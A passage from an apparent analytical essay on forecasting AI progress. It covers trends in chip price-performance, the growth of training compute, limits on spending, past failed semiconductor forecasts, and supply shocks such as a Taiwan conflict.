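Later measurements ruled out that particular curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. In its January 2026 table, METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could hardly be above seven hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

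Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for training it to reason. Such a product can look exponential because its proportional growth rate is the sum of the two curves' rates. Each S-curve adds a roughly constant amount early on and nothing once it levels off, so growth slows in steps unless new S-curves begin. They estimate that the reasoning curve would pass its steepest point in June 2026, after which only further breakthroughs could keep growth exponential.

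### False alarms and missed targets

People have been predicting the end of progress in chips for half a century. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) recalls claims from 1977 and 1986 that printing circuits with light was finished. Byte (1997) reported that more and more commentators expected factory costs to flatten Moore's curve. Factories did become far more expensive, but transistor counts kept rising. Physics World reports that Moore told an interviewer he could never see more than a couple of generations ahead before hitting some kind of wall, but "those walls keep receding".

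In a more recent warning, Asterisk calculated in 2023 that if memory bandwidth kept growing at its old pace, and developers did not let the time spent moving data more than double, the computation in the largest training runs could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. It described this as a world with "GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, though a product name is weak evidence of how much computation has grown. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, also released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 25 times as many as GPT-4. Asterisk had presented its scenario as one possibility and listed ways to avoid it, such as stacked memory and algorithms that move less data.

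Optimists have been just as wrong about clock speed. In 2002 Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, expected 30-gigahertz processors by 2010. The forecasts in the industry's roadmap were lower, but still far too high. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) summarised the work of 839 experts, who forecast that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016.

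These roadmaps were accurate for a few years. According to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), manufacturers were just reaching the 2.1 gigahertz that the 1999 edition had set for that year. The 2001 edition forecast 4.0 gigahertz for 2004, and Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor that November. A forecaster who checked the roadmap's accuracy at the end of 2004 would have had good reason to trust it, but clock speeds then stopped following the trend.

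The experts knew about the obstacle. Allan and colleagues warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limit of their packages more than 25-fold by the end of the roadmap. The roadmap was also partly a list of targets, and it marked those that nobody yet knew how to meet, so it was not purely a forecast.

The same document was too pessimistic about transistor counts. It expected the number on a processor to double only every three years after 2001, which would have made it 32 times as large by 2016. Doubling every two years, which is close to the long-run average, would have made it 181 times as large. The failed forecasts of the end of Moore's law are good evidence that engineers find ways to keep making progress, but not that any one measure will stay on trend.

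### Ten years at 49%

In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) still estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar was growing 49% a year. Over ten years, that rate multiplies performance per dollar by 54, while the ends of the estimate's confidence interval, 36% and 66% a year, give factors of 22 and 159. The highest result is about seven times the lowest, even though each calculation assumes a constant rate.

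If the growth rate changes, the result can easily fall outside that range. If growth starts at 49% a year and its logarithmic rate halves after five years, the ten-year gain is 20-fold. If the logarithmic rate instead shrinks by a tenth every year, the gain is 13-fold.

Treating the series as a random walk gives a much wider range. Epoch AI has twelve quarters of data, which give eleven quarterly changes. For eleven changes (m = 11) and a forecast 40 quarters ahead (τ = 40), Farmer and Lafond's formula attributes almost 80% of the expected squared error to not knowing the average rate. The changes have a standard deviation of about 0.10. A rough calculation, which doesn't correct for correlation between successive shocks, gives a 95% interval for the ten-year gain of 1.6-fold to 540-fold. This interval is too wide to be of much use, and forecasters can narrow it only with other evidence,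 such as longer price records, manufacturers' plans and physical limits.

### The growth of training runs

Forecasts of AI usually rely on a faster trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computation that goes into training leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. For AI models in general since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold and attributes most of it to higher spending. The computation in a training run is

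operations = money spent on the run × operations per dollar

If operations per dollar grow 1.49-fold a year, the other factor in the fivefold annual growth is 5/1.49, or about 3.4. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement in operations per dollar accounts for a quarter of the growth (0.40 out of 1.61). Developers supply most of the rest by using more chips and running them for longer.

A direct estimate of costs gives a somewhat lower figure. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) valued the chip time of large training runs at cloud rental prices and found that costs grew 2.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.2. Multiplied by 1.49, this accounts for growth of 3.9-fold a year. Developers have also learned to use a larger share of their chips' peak speed. Epoch AI found that this share rose about 1.1-fold a year, though only 22 models had usable data. The rest of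 the gap may reflect differences in the models and years covered.

Longer runs can't add to the growth in training computation for much longer. Runs of more than a year are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, because a developer would be finishing a model with outdated chips and methods. A six-month run can therefore double in length only once. The speed of the hardware in the largest runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training computation would also grow about 2.4-fold a year, and its logarithmic growth rate would fall by almost half.

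Even at 2.4-fold a year, the largest runs have grown slightly faster than the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which has grown 2.3-fold a year, so they have taken up a growing share of the total. Planned data centres would grow at a similar pace, about 2.2-fold a year. The largest known data centre in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta expects one with 3.7 million by January 2028. Developers could make runs grow faster for a while by spreading each one over several sites.

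Spending has a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's spending, which covers running models for customers as well as training, rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. If it kept growing fourfold a year, it would exceed the world economy's annual output, roughly $120 trillion, in less than six years. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, training computation can grow only a little faster than price-performance.

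### How forecasters handle the slowdown

In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra assumed that performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, which was close to what studies of GPUs had found. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years, less than a third of the growth at Epoch's rate of 49% a year. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. For language models, estimates of this reduction now range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, so estimates of progress in software have changed far more than estimates of progress in chips.

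The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, builds the slowdown into its forecasts. In estimates made for its model in 2025, training computation grows 4.5-fold a year until 2027, then slows to 1.55-fold a year by 2031. The lower rate is almost exactly what would result if chips improved 49% a year and spending grew 4% a year. Software improves 6.3-fold a year at first, which includes an allowance for gains that grow with the size of the training run. From about 2028, the number of researchers at leading companies grows 10% a year instead of 50%, which slows the part of software progress that depends on people.

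Epoch AI mostly publishes measured trends with uncertainty intervals, and warns separately about what could end them. The philosopher Toby Ord is more definite, and said in a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He and the AI Futures Project differ by only about a year on when growth will slow. Spending figures for late 2026 show little sign of a slowdown yet, but both expect it to come later.

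Forecasts that leave out the slowdown can be badly wrong. If training computation grew fivefold every year for ten years, it would increase almost ten-million-fold. If annual growth dropped to 1.55-fold after the first three years, the total increase would be only about 2,700-fold.

### What could stop improvement

Farmer and Lafond's model gives transistors a less than one in 100,000 chance of being no cheaper after ten years, and DRAM a chance of just under 1%. These figures are too low because the model leaves out events absent from its data, such as a war between major chipmaking countries.

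A war over Taiwan is the most obvious danger. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. If its factories there stopped, chips would become scarce and expensive at once. Samsung and Intel could still make advanced chips, and engineers elsewhere would still know how to design them, but replacing the lost factories would take years. If a shock multiplies prices by F while price-performance otherwise keeps growing at rate g, buyers are back where they started after

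ln F / g years

Setbacks last longer when progress is slower. Making up for a lasting fivefold rise would take four years at 49% a year, but 17 years at 10% a year, about the rate at which imec plans to increase logic density.

The loss of ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, would do less immediate damage, because existing machines would keep working as long as owners could get parts. But logic density might stop rising for most of a decade. ASML took nine years to get from prototype to production, and a new maker would have to train suppliers as well as build the machine. Chip designers and programmers could still make progress with existing processes.

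Governments could also restrict computing, as the United States already does through its export rules for China. A limit on the size of training runs would slow the software gains that depend on scale, but it wouldn't stop chips from getting cheaper. To stop improvement altogether, the main chipmaking countries would have to restrict research on manufacturing, chip design and software indefinitely. A technology can get worse on one measure for decades, as nuclear power did in the United States. Its electricity became two to three times as expensive, which Farmer and Lafond attribute partly to the cost of making it safer. But small teams can improve software almost anywhere, so a ban on software research would be much harder to enforce than rules for power stations.

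Price-performance can fall for a year or two, as it did for buyers of memory in early 2026. A decade without any improvement in tasks per dollar is much less likely, because the gains from manufacturing, design and software would all have to stop, or one of them would have to reverse fast enough to cancel the others. If software for language models keeps improving threefold a year, it would take about 18 months to make up for a fivefold rise in chip prices. The recovery would probably take longer in practice, since expensive chips would also mean smaller training runs and fewer experiments.
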